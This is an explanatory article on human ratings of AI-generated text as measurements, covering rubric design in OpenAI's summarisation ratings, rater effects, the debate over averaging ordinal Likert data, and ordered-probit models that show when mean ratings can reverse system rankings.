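# Human ratings of AI behaviour as measurements: rating scales, rater effects and Rasch models

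## What does a rating of a model's behaviour record?

A human rating of AI behaviour is a number that a person gives to a model's output, such as a reply, a summary or a translation. The person judges one dimension of the output, such as helpfulness or coherence, and picks one of several ordered categories, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Researchers usually average the ratings for each model or model version and compare the averages. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes from people's answers, have worked with the same kind of data for decades, mostly from examinations and surveys.

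The most familiar use of ratings is to rank systems. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), a study of how language models handle figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic, three doctoral students rated 20 outputs from each of 19 models on a 5-point scale. The small model JAIS-590M came last with a mean of 1.15. Developers also use human judgements to train models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on a language model from the chip company NVIDIA, used them to build a second model that scores replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Those scores then contributed to the reward during further training.

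Human ratings are also the standard for assessing AI judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people, so any flaw in the human ratings carries over into the assessment. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation. Of those from 2025, 46% used AI judges and 43% used human evaluation. Only 254 of the 679 papers with AI judges compared the judge with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) made this comparison with two judges, nine human raters and 300 responses.

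### One rating from start to finish

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. They then tried the same models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models' summaries of these articles were about half as long as those from models trained on news, which made them hard to compare directly, so the team collected ratings on 7-point scales. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, count 6,312 ratings in these data, given by 15 raters to summaries from 19 systems. Two of the 19 are not models. One is the set of reference summaries, which are human-written highlights from the news sites, and the other is "lead-3", the first three sentences of each article.

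OpenAI recruited its raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, and paid them by the hour. The researchers first rated a small set of summaries themselves, then wrote instructions, tested them on a few raters and brought in a larger group. For each of four dimensions, the raters had a question to answer, descriptions of the scores 1, 4 and 7, and some Reddit summaries with the researchers' own scores and reasons.

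| Dimension | Question | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Is the summary easy to understand on its own? | Impossible to understand | Errors or unclear wording make it somewhat hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Do its facts match the source? | Entirely wrong or invented | At least one substantial claim that the source lacks or contradicts | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
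| Coverage | Does it contain the important information? | Nothing relevant | At least one important piece missing | Everything important |
| Overall quality | How well does it represent the source? | Terrible | Acceptable, with much room for improvement | Excellent |

An extra rule for accuracy capped the score at 5 for any summary with an unsupported statement, however small. This left raters few reasons to give a 6, and the instructions referred confused raters to a list of frequently asked questions. For news, the researchers also told raters to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points.

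The documentation for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* dataset (2020) contains one complete rating of a news summary. The article reports that the Newcastle footballer Moussa Sissoko faces punishment by his club after a dangerous tackle and a red card against Liverpool. The summary is the human-written reference. Its last two sentences state that the head coach, John Carver, cares only about results, not performances, and that Newcastle are 13th in the table.

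The rater wrote in a note that a reader would take Carver's remark to be about Monday's match, when he meant the upcoming ones. For the league position, the rater wrote only "13th??", and the article does not give that position. The rater also complained that the summary does not properly explain the teams, the result or the second yellow card. The scores were 5 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 3 for overall quality and 2 for coherence.

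Two of these scores follow fairly directly from the instructions. The stray "13th" rules out anything above 5 for accuracy, and missing information fits a 4 for coverage. The 2 for coherence is harder to explain. Each sentence is grammatical, and the rater was told not to weigh flow heavily, so another careful person could have chosen 4 or 5 without breaking a rule. The overall 3 falls between "terrible" and "acceptable", and has no description in the rubric.

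### Four influences on the number

One influence on a rating is the output itself, which is what researchers want to learn about. The "13th" is in the summary, and it is typical of the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which raters had scored lead-3 at least three points above the reference. In these cases, 10 of the references contained information absent from the article, and 13 left out a key point. The news sites had written the references as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline.

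The rating also depends on how the dimension is worded. Without the cap at 5, a rater might have taken one point off for the league position instead of two. Raters also agree more on some dimensions than on others. *Poolwise* (2026) reports the reliability of a single rater, meaning how closely one rater's scores matched those of the others, in HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of chatbot replies. It was 0.62 for helpfulness and only 0.26 for coherence. One possible reason is that nearly all the replies were coherent, so the differences between coherence scores would be mostly noise.

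A rating can also reflect the person who gives it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes judgements of paired replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Raters from one vendor mostly gave firm verdicts, near −2 or 2, while raters from another vendor, who handled the multilingual prompts, mostly gave scores near the middle. The paper suggests that the first vendor may have trained its raters to commit themselves, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the replies differed less. The score distributions alone are not enough to decide between these explanations, because the two vendors worked on different prompts.

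Finally, raters can only choose from the categories they are given. The HelpSteer3 raters had no option for "equally good", yet the dataset contains zeros because the researchers averaged three scores and rounded the result. The number of categories also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that AI judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale.

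### What a mean rating merges

A system's score is usually the mean of its ratings over all outputs and raters. For overall quality on the news articles, Stiennon and colleagues report 6.23 for lead-3, 5.92 for the language model T5, 5.54 for the reference summaries and 5.25 for the larger of their own models trained with human feedback. All four influences affect each of these means, and we can't tell from the means alone how much each contributed.

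If each rating is the quality of the summary plus the rater's personal offset, positive for generous raters and negative for harsh ones, then the difference between two mean ratings is the difference in average quality plus the difference in average offset. The reference summaries had a mean rating 0.29 points higher than the human-feedback model's summaries. Two equally good sets of summaries would show the same gap if one rater scored a full point below everyone else and supplied 40% of the model's ratings but 11% of the references'.

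OpenAI's design offers some protection against the effects of raters' habits, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish still obtained a different ranking of the systems when they modelled those habits.

Ratings can also reflect a real difference between outputs other than the one a reader has in mind. Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and longer summaries tended to score higher for coverage. Stiennon and colleagues used a linear regression to predict lead-3's score at 314 characters, and it fell from 6.23 to 5.68. Most of lead-3's lead over the references, 0.55 of 0.69 points, was therefore associated with length.

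Anyone who uses such scores therefore needs to know under what conditions a difference between two mean ratings reflects a difference in behaviour.

### Constructs, latent quality and logits

A construct is the property that ratings are meant to capture, and researchers should define it before anyone rates. For example, an examination board that tests command of French has to decide in advance whether accent counts. A particular student's level of French is a latent quality, which examiners can't see and have to infer from the student's answers. Coherence is likewise a construct, the actual coherence of the Sissoko summary is a latent quality, and the rater's 2 is one piece of evidence about it. Psychometricians write latent quality as θ (theta).

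Operationalism, as Williams (2021) explains it in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, is the view that an attribute is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. On that view, the coherence of a summary is simply the score it received. This makes it difficult to say that a rater scored a summary too low, yet any correction for harsh raters assumes that raters can do so.

Researchers who do accept latent qualities usually connect them to ratings through probabilities, and they express those probabilities as odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

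logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Even odds are 0 logits, a probability of 80% is about 1.39 logits, and a probability of 20% is about −1.39. Moving up the scale one logit at a time, from 0 to 3, takes the probability from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. Each step multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the gain in probability shrinks as the probability nears 100%.

In OpenAI's Reddit results, for example, people preferred summaries from a model trained with human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained without human feedback, the rate was 43%. These rates are 0.45 and −0.28 in logits, a difference of 0.73.

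Effects can be added in logits without ever producing a probability below 0 or above 1. If the quality of a summary raises the log-odds of a 6 over a 5 by one logit, and a harsh rater lowers them by one, the two ratings are equally likely. This additivity is the basis of item response theory, a family of models that explain each response by latent properties of what is measured and of how it is measured.

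### Single items, summed scales and the size of a step

Each of OpenAI's four questions is closer to a Likert item than to a Likert scale, though researchers often call such ratings "Likert scales". Both terms are named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who published his method for measuring attitudes in 1932. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, define an item as one statement together with its answer options. A Likert scale is a set of items about the same thing. A respondent answers them together, and the researcher sums or averages the scores. To measure coherence this way, a researcher might ask raters how much they agree with several statements, such as "I understood the text at first reading" and "Each sentence followed from the one before", and add up the answers.

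AI evaluations rarely sum the answers to several questions into one score. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on text generation, 37 of which used Likert scales, and found only one that treated the scale as a sum. Raters still usually answer one question per dimension, as in the Moroccan study. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) instead presents a full questionnaire, which 193 people filled in after trying each of two chatbots.

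When a scale has several items, odd wording in one of them affects the total less. Researchers disagree about whether the total also has equal steps, which would make it an interval scale rather than only an ordinal one. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its values. Williams gives the example of three people who describe themselves as very satisfied with life, moderately satisfied and moderately dissatisfied. Codes of 3, 2 and 1 record this order correctly, but so do 1234, 6 and 0.45. An interval scale also fixes which differences are equal, as a thermometer does. If the mercury rises 10 millimetres between the freezer and the fridge and another 5 between the fridge and the living room, and if mercury expands evenly, then the first difference in temperature is twice the second. Codes of 0, 2 and 3 preserve that ratio, but codes of 0, 1 and 3 do not. The psychologist S. S. Stevens based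 a rule about which statistics are permissible on this distinction.

Amidei and colleagues think a summed scale can more plausibly be treated as interval data, because they assume that a person who answers all the items together, with the same labels, treats the steps between the labels as equal. Williams denies that summing can turn ordinal answers into interval ones. He argues that it may bring the distribution closer to a bell curve but doesn't show whether two differences are equal.

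The case is even weaker for a single item. On OpenAI's accuracy scale, a response rated 4 contains a substantial false claim, one rated 5 contains a trivial one, and one rated 7 contains none. In a mean, the step from 5 to 7 counts twice as much as the step from 4 to 5, but nothing in the rubric or the raters' training established that it should.

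## What does averaging ratings assume?

The usual objection to averaging ordinal data goes back to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, without agreeing. Stevens proposed defining measurement as any assignment of numerals according to a rule, but restricting what researchers may compute from the numerals.

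In restating Stevens's argument, *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about lengths should not depend on which of them the researcher used. On an interval scale, the legitimate recodings multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, any recoding that keeps the order is legitimate. Stevens allows a statistic on a given scale only if it remains valid under all of that scale's legitimate recodings. The median is therefore allowed on an ordinal scale, because the case in the middle stays in the middle, but the mean is allowed only from the interval scale upwards.

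### A reversal with four ratings

Suppose raters use a 4-point scale. They give both of system A's outputs a 3, and they give system B's two outputs a 1 and a 4. The researcher then changes the number assigned to the top category but keeps the categories in the same order.

| System | Ratings | Mean if top = 4 | Mean if top = 5 | Mean if top = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
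| B | 1 and top | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

A leads with the usual code and B leads with the last one, although no rater has changed an answer. A mean equals the lowest code plus, for each step up the scale, the size of that step times the share of ratings that reach it. All of A's ratings reach categories 2 and 3 and none reach 4, while half of B's ratings reach each of the three. If d₂, d₃ and d₄ are the sizes of the steps up to categories 2, 3 and 4, then

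mean(A) − mean(B) = 0.5·d₂ + 0.5·d₃ − 0.5·d₄

So A leads only if the top step is smaller than the two lower steps together. Ordinal data contain no information about that.

Many comparisons are more robust than this one. If the share of ratings reaching each step is at least as large for A as for B, no term in the sum is negative, so B can't have the higher average under any numerical coding that preserves the order of the categories. Statisticians call this stochastic ordering, and anyone with the full distribution of ratings can check for it.

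Even then, the choice of codes can affect whether a difference looks like chance. Williams compares the life satisfaction of two pet owners and two people without pets, where both owners are more satisfied than either of the others. A t-test gives p = .106 if the four answers are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, and p < .001 if they are coded 0, 1, 1000 and 1002. The Mann-Whitney test gives p = .33 both times because it uses only ranks.

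Stevens conceded that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and he did not want to ban them. But he called them "in error to the extent that the successive intervals on the scale are unequal".

### Lord's football numbers

The best-known reply is Frederic Lord's two-page story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine. He used to teach his students never to average test scores, because scores are only ordinal. Shirt numbers are not even ordinal, since they only tell players apart, but the freshmen complain that theirs are too low.

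A statistician finds that the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. The standard error is 16/√1600 = 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is 10 standard errors too low. If their numbers were drawn at random, the probability of such a gap would be below 1 in 100, whatever the shape of the distribution. The professor objects that you can't add these numbers, and the statistician replies that they "don't remember where they came from". The professor later draws more than a billion random samples, and only two have means that far off.

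Lord is right that the arithmetic of sampling works for any set of numbers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, deny that this refutes Stevens. The shirt numbers only label players, but the statistician's conclusion is about how strongly someone has biased the machine towards low numbers. They prove that the mean measures this bias on an interval scale. They also point to a 1954 follow-up, which only three papers had cited by 2009, in which Lord accepted that researchers should use rank-based statistics if they want a conclusion about an ordinal property that does not depend on how the property is coded as numbers.

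For ratings, the equivalent of the machine is the whole process that produces the codes. With enough ratings, a test can show that this process yields higher numbers for A than for B. Concluding that A's outputs are more coherent on average requires a further assumption, because the same test on the recoded ratings could favour B.

### Robust tests and summed scales

A second group of replies comes from medical education. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a guide for researchers in that field, endorses a review by Geoff Norman. Norman argued from real and simulated data that t-tests and similar methods work with ordinal ratings and are generally more robust than rank-based tests. A test is robust if its error rates stay close to their nominal values when the data violate its assumptions, for instance by not following a bell curve. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016),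 a paper on collecting texts from crowdworkers, quotes Norman as saying that researchers may use t-tests and similar methods "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion".

Simulation can partly test how far that assurance holds, and *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) reports results less favourable to it. But even perfect robustness would not settle Stevens's objection. Suppose that A and B each have 500 outputs, with ratings in the same proportions as in the four-rating example. A t-test then finds a clear lead for A with one code and for B with the other. Both results are correct about the coded means, but the test can't show which code is right.

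Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, make a stronger claim than Norman does. They argue that summing at least eight reasonably related items produces interval data, whether or not a single item does. They compare this to chemistry, where molecules have properties that their atoms lack.

The recoding test also applies to sums. On an eight-item questionnaire about coherence with answers from 1 to 5, an output that gets eight 4s totals 32, and one that gets four 5s and four 2s totals 28. If the top answer counts as 7 instead of 5, the second total rises to 36 and exceeds the first. Such mixed answers are rarer when the items are closely related, which is an advantage of long questionnaires, but the totals still depend on the numerical spacing of the answers.

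Williams objects to Carifio and Perla's argument because summing ratings doesn't show which differences are equal. For instance, a total doesn't show whether an output that moves from 16 to 20 gains as much coherence as one that moves from 32 to 36. (Researchers dispute whether Rasch models can settle such questions.) Sums might still have equal steps, just as molecules have properties that their atoms lack, but somebody would have to demonstrate this for the particular questionnaire. Carifio and Perla support the general claim that sums have equal steps mainly with two studies of vocational preferences that Carifio published in the 1970s.

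Their defence would not help most AI evaluations, which usually have one question per dimension. Carifio and Perla write that researchers should analyse a single item only "very rarely". According to Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, researchers largely agree that methods which assume equal steps are unsuitable for single items; they still disagree about whether those methods suit sums of several items.

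Williams takes a position between Stevens and the critics. He points out that the proofs behind a t-test or a regression rest on assumptions about errors, such as that they are independent and average zero, and that levels of measurement play no part in them. Ordinal data alone are therefore not a reason to reject a t-test. But an ordinal scale can cause those assumptions to fail. Lead-3, for example, had a mean near the top of OpenAI's 7-point scale. If some of its summaries were better than a 7 requires, raters could still only give them a 7, and the ratings would understate the best system more than the others. The measurement error would then depend on the system, but a regression comparing systems assumes that it doesn't. Williams adds, following work by Liddell and Kruschke, that averaging several items does not remove this problem.

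### The mean as a scoring rule

Williams also objects to Stevens that a researcher who deliberately chose the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4 may not care whether her conclusions would hold under every other order-preserving code, such as one that used 1000 and 1002. On this view, a mean rating resembles points in a football league. Organisers who award three points for a win and one for a draw are deciding how much a win should count, not measuring it. Likewise, anyone who averages ratings from 1 to 5 is deciding that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5.

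It is hard to compare sets of ratings without deciding how to weigh changes at different points on the scale. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, a blog post on statistics, gives the example of a treatment after which more people feel slightly unwell but fewer feel terrible. Anyone who says whether the treatment helped has taken a position on that trade-off. Under mild mathematical conditions, any consistent ranking of all possible distributions of ratings is equivalent to giving each distribution a single number and comparing the numbers.

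Comparing ranks in pairs looks like a way out, but it can lead in a circle. Let system A have the ratings 3, 3, 3, system B 2, 2, 5 and system C 1, 4, 4. If we compare each rating of one system with each rating of another, A beats B in 6 of 9 comparisons, B beats C in 5 of 9, and C beats A in 6 of 9. No recoding that keeps the order changes these results, and they yield no winner. (All three means are 3.0.)

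Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, identify what averaging ratings assumes. They treat a rating as an estimate of utility (how good an output is for the rater) and a system as a lottery over outputs, so the mean rating estimates the lottery's expected utility. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, expected utility reflects a person's preferences between lotteries only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers system X to system Y still prefers it after both are mixed with the same share of a third system's outputs. If the third system sometimes produces offensive text, both mixtures may be unusable, and the person may no longer prefer one to the other even though their mean ratings still differ.

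Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also show that equal steps between categories don't guarantee that mean ratings put systems in the right order. Imagine a rater who perceives quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Two outputs of quality 2.1 and 3.1 get a 3 and a 4, so their mean rating is 3.5, though their mean quality is 2.6. Two outputs of quality 3.0 get a mean rating of only 3, though their mean quality is higher. Rounding can reverse the order only if the true difference in means is less than one category, but differences between competing systems are often that small. Averaging across people also assumes that they agree on what the best and worst possible outputs are and give them the same scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think reference texts can ensure this in machine translation, but not in open-ended tasks such as storytelling.

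Using the mean as a value judgement is defensible when someone can say what each step on the scale is worth and why. A publisher might find that each step up a 5-point scale saves an editor about ten minutes of repairs. The mean rating then tracks editing time, and changing the top category's score would misstate it. The publisher also needs to fix the scores before seeing the results, because in the four-rating example a researcher could choose the winner by changing the top category's score. The result can show that A is better for this publisher, but not that A is more coherent by a measured amount.

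The assumption of equal steps is harder to defend for harmfulness. On a scale where 5 is the most harmful, changing one reply's rating from 1 to 5 raises the average as much as changing four replies' ratings from 1 to 2. A developer who thinks one dangerous reply is worse than four slightly tactless ones should not average those ratings with the usual codes.

Researchers can choose unequally spaced scores, but almost none do. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (Sönning, 2025) describes a review of 4,441 publications from linguistics journals in which Sönning found one exception, by Serge Sharoff. Sharoff had people judge how far a text fits a description such as "informative report", and scored the four answers 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. He had worded the top answer, "strongly or very much so", to stand well above "somewhat or partly". Sönning checked the scores against experiments in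 which people placed such adverbs on an 11-point scale. The results supported the large gap at the top and suggested it should be even larger, with scores of roughly 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.

### What evaluators of generated text do

In practice, evaluators average ratings and rarely give a reason. Amidei and colleagues found 37 papers that used Likert scales and 48 that used other rating scales. They classed a paper as treating its scale as interval if it used statistics such as means and t-tests. By this criterion, 31 of the Likert papers and 37 of the others treated their scales as interval, and only 3 of these 68 papers justified the choice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the Likert figure as 31 of 38, but the review's table has 37. Because the classification depends only on the statistics used, many of the 68 papers may come from researchers who had no view about equal steps.

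*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* justifies averaging its ratings by citing Norman, as well as Carifio and Perla. It analyses ratings of informativeness, naturalness and phrasing, and Carifio and Perla's argument would apply to each of these only if its score were the sum of answers to several questions.

More recently, Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the main 2024 conference in a neighbouring field, human-computer interaction. They counted 257 tests that compared several groups or factors on ordinal measures. Of these, 71 were forms of analysis of variance, which compares means. Another 60 used the aligned rank transform, which computes averages from the raw codes before ranking, though many researchers consider it safe for ordinal data because it ends in ranks. About half of the tests therefore relied on the spacing of the categories. The popular Wilcoxon signed-rank test also relies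 on this spacing, because it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression, which predicts the probability of each category without assuming that the categories are equally spaced. They found 10 uses of the cumulative link model, the type they favour. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) applied one, alongside signed-rank tests, to people's ratings of answers from therapists and language models. But the model's outcome was the difference between two ratings, and subtracting ratings brings back part of the equal-spacing assumption that the model was meant to avoid.

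## How often do averages of ratings mislead?

Recoding the categories can reverse the order of two mean ratings. To find out how often means mislead, researchers compare a system's mean rating with its assumed or estimated quality. This requires a model of how quality turns into ratings, usually the ordered-probit model. Studies that use this model, and others that recode real data, suggest that means rarely reverse a clear difference between systems whose ratings have similar distributions. Means are less reliable for small differences and for claims that one difference is larger than another.

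### Cutting a continuous quality into categories

In the ordered-probit model, the latent qualities of a system's outputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Thresholds cut the latent scale into one stretch per category, so a 5-point scale has four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄. An output below τ₁ gets a 1, an output between τ₁ and τ₂ gets a 2, and anything above τ₄ gets a 5. The probability of category k is the area under the curve between two neighbouring thresholds:

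P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. The second term is 0 for the lowest category, and the first term is 1 for the highest.

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, fit this model to a US survey that asked 829 people whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The answers were "definitely not", "probably not", "probably" and "definitely". For people with moderate religious beliefs, they fix μ at 0 and σ at 1, and estimate thresholds of −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57. "Probably" therefore covers 1.21 on the latent scale, about twice as much as "probably not", which covers 0.61. The predicted share of moderates who answer "probably not" is Φ(−0.64) − Φ(−1.25) = 0.261 − 0.106 = 0.155. In the survey, 41 of the 272 moderates (15.1%) did. The estimated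 mean for people with liberal religious beliefs is 0.31 higher, with the same thresholds.

### What a reversal requires

Suppose that two systems differ only in their latent mean, μ. The share of a system's ratings above category k is Φ((μ − τₖ)/σ), which rises with μ for every k. The two systems' ratings are therefore stochastically ordered, as described earlier, and unequal steps can't reverse the order of their average ratings. Within this model, the order can reverse only if the systems differ in spread or raters apply different thresholds to them.

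A difference in spread can have a large effect. Take thresholds of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5 and two systems with the following latent distributions:

| System | μ | σ | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 10.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 4.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.5% | 4.94 |

A has a higher latent mean than B, but its mean rating is 0.74 points lower. All four thresholds are below both latent means, so the scale distinguishes among bad outputs but not among good ones. About 23% of A's outputs, and almost none of B's, have a latent quality above 2, but raters can't rate them higher than 5. A's bad outputs are spread over all the lower categories.

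This reversal arises because the latent mean includes differences in quality within the top category, which the ratings don't record. Unequal steps between the codes are not the cause, since B has a larger share of ratings above every threshold and no recoding would put A ahead.

Whether A is the better system depends partly on what people use it for. Someone who generates twenty slogans and keeps the best one may prefer A, but one in ten of A's outputs gets the lowest rating, so anyone who needs a correct answer about a drug dose will prefer B. The mean rating scores each of these failures up to four points below a 5 and gives brilliant outputs no extra credit. In the latent mean, A's brilliant outputs make up for its failures.

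It is also uncertain whether the brilliant outputs exist, because the ratings contain no information about how quality is distributed above −0.5. The model's estimate of A's best outputs comes from the spread of its worst ones, since a bell curve is symmetric. If A were instead usually adequate, sometimes terrible and never brilliant, it could receive exactly the same ratings with a latent mean below B's. A scale with a harder top category could help decide between these accounts. If the threshold for a 6 were at 1, the model would predict that 40% of A's outputs and 8% of B's reach it. The larger σ could also come from raters disagreeing more about A's outputs than about B's.

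### Reversals in published data

The best-known case against averaging is *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018), which reviewed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert". All of those that analysed ordinal data used methods that treat the codes as equally spaced numbers. *Ordinal Models*, an introductory text, puts the number of articles at 68.

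Liddell and Kruschke used the ordered-probit model to demonstrate three kinds of error. The first is a false alarm, in which two groups have the same latent mean but different mean ratings. If A's latent mean in the example were 0.3, the same as B's, its mean rating would still be only 4.09, and with enough ratings the gap would be significant in a t-test. The second is a miss, in which the latent means differ but the mean ratings are equal. The third is a reversal like the one in the table.

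Their real data include star ratings of films. For one pair of films, a t-test and the ordered-probit model give clearly opposite answers about which has the higher mean, and the ordered-probit model reproduces the distribution of stars much better. The blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) repeats the analysis with an equal-spacing model that has the same Bayesian structure as the ordered-probit one. It reaches the same conclusion, so the disagreement doesn't come from comparing a Bayesian method with a classical test.

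The better fit is good evidence that the ordered-probit model describes the star ratings more accurately. It is weaker evidence about which film is better, because there is no independent measure of film quality to compare with the latent means, and because a film with many 5-star ratings raises the same doubt as system A.

These demonstrations also can't show how common reversals are. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) asserts that AI leaderboards treat ordinal scores as interval data and that this "produces systematic inversions in estimated effects". Someone would have to count reversals across many leaderboards to support the claim that they are systematic.

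Rank-based tests would not have prevented such errors. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) argues that the choice between a t-test and a rank test matters less than whether one distribution is higher than the other across the whole scale. In its example, a March 2020 survey, more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their state's officials were handling the pandemic. Trump received more ratings of "excellent" (24% against 21%) but also far more of "poor" (32% against 8%). Any single number that puts one ahead hides this. When the paper splits respondents by party, the conflict disappears, with Republicans rating Trump above state officials across the scale and Democrats rating him below them.

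An evaluator of AI systems can do the same with types of prompt. If one system gets more 5s and also more 1s than another, it may be better at code and worse at legal questions, in which case comparing the systems separately on each would be more useful than comparing their overall averages.

### How often the spacing of the codes matters

The most systematic count comes from an economics paper, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), in which Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing. These contained about 28,000 regression coefficients, each an estimate of how something such as unemployment relates to people's answers. For each coefficient, they calculated how uneven the steps of the scale would have to be to change its sign. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between the numbers assigned to neighbouring answers, divided by the largest standard deviation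 possible on that scale. The result is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale.

In the earlier example of four ratings, one system received two 3s and the other a 1 and a 4. The two systems tie if the top gap is as large as the two lower gaps together. The least uneven gaps that produce a tie are 1, 1 and 2, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 as shares of the scale. Their standard deviation is 0.118 and the maximum is 0.471, so their unevenness on this measure is 0.25. Sharoff's scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 for descriptions of texts have this spacing.

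Kaiser and Lepinteur found that about 60% of the coefficients could change sign under some recoding that keeps the answers in order. To judge which recodings are realistic, they ran experiments on how people use answer scales, and found that most people space the categories evenly or almost evenly. About 25% of the coefficients could change sign under the recodings that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible. Results were similar for 23,104 coefficients from another 16 papers on topics such as trust and attitudes to risk.

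A quarter is a lot, but it counts results that could reverse, including many estimates that were close to zero to begin with. Precise estimates held up much better. Roughly 95% of the coefficients originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under every order-preserving recoding. Coefficients with original p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were highly vulnerable even to plausible recodings.

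Ratios between effects were the most sensitive to the assumed spacing between scale points. Kaiser and Lepinteur could usually confirm whether unemployment and income were positively or negatively related to wellbeing, but their estimate of how much income would offset unemployment varied substantially with that spacing. By the same logic, a developer can be more confident that two changes in training both raised helpfulness than that the first helped twice as much as the second.

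The percentages themselves may not carry over to ratings of AI outputs. The 0 to 10 scales people use to rate their own lives mostly have labels only at the two ends, so it is natural to treat the steps as equal. OpenAI's accuracy rubric gives raters more reason to treat the steps as unequal, because it caps the score at 5 if there is any unsupported statement.

Other studies compare statistical tests, and their results often support averaging. In *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale*, Mircioiu and Atkinson (2017) used a survey in which pharmacists rated the importance of 50 professional skills from 1 to 4. They compared the 183 community pharmacists' ratings for every pair of skills, using one test based on means and another based on ranks. The two tests agreed in 94% of the 1,225 comparisons. In the other 76, only the test based on means found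 a significant difference.

Mircioiu and Atkinson attribute the agreement to large groups and similarly shaped distributions, the conditions under which a reversal is least likely. But agreement between two tests does not show that either orders the latent means correctly. With enough ratings, both tests would rank system B above system A.

*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of how viewers rate captions, makes the more relevant comparison by refitting three linear models as ordinal ones. According to the paper, the two kinds of model should give similar results for ratings of caption quality, because few of those ratings were at either end of the 7-point scale. Ratings of how well viewers understood the captions were more bunched together, with up to 37% in the top category. A large share of ratings in the top category is a reason to distrust the mean, and it is easy to check for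 in any set of ratings.

### Small differences between systems

A comparison of means can put two systems in the right order and still fail to detect the difference between them. Howcroft and Rieser tested this with simulated evaluations of generated text. They first fitted ordered-probit models to six real datasets of about 4,000 to 41,000 ratings each, to get realistic thresholds and variation between raters and between texts. They then simulated comparisons of two systems with 3 or 10 ratings per text, 50, 100 or 500 texts per system, and latent differences of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between thresholds. For each combination, they generated 100 experiments and counted how often a linear model and an ordinal model each detected the difference.

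The ordinal model detected the difference between systems more often than the linear model in every condition, and it did about as well with 50 texts as the linear model did with 100. Its advantage was largest when differences were small and ratings varied a lot. In the real datasets, 9 of the 12 estimated differences between systems were below three quarters of a threshold distance. Howcroft and Rieser calculate that a study with 100 texts and three ratings each would need an ordinal model to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, unless the ratings varied little.

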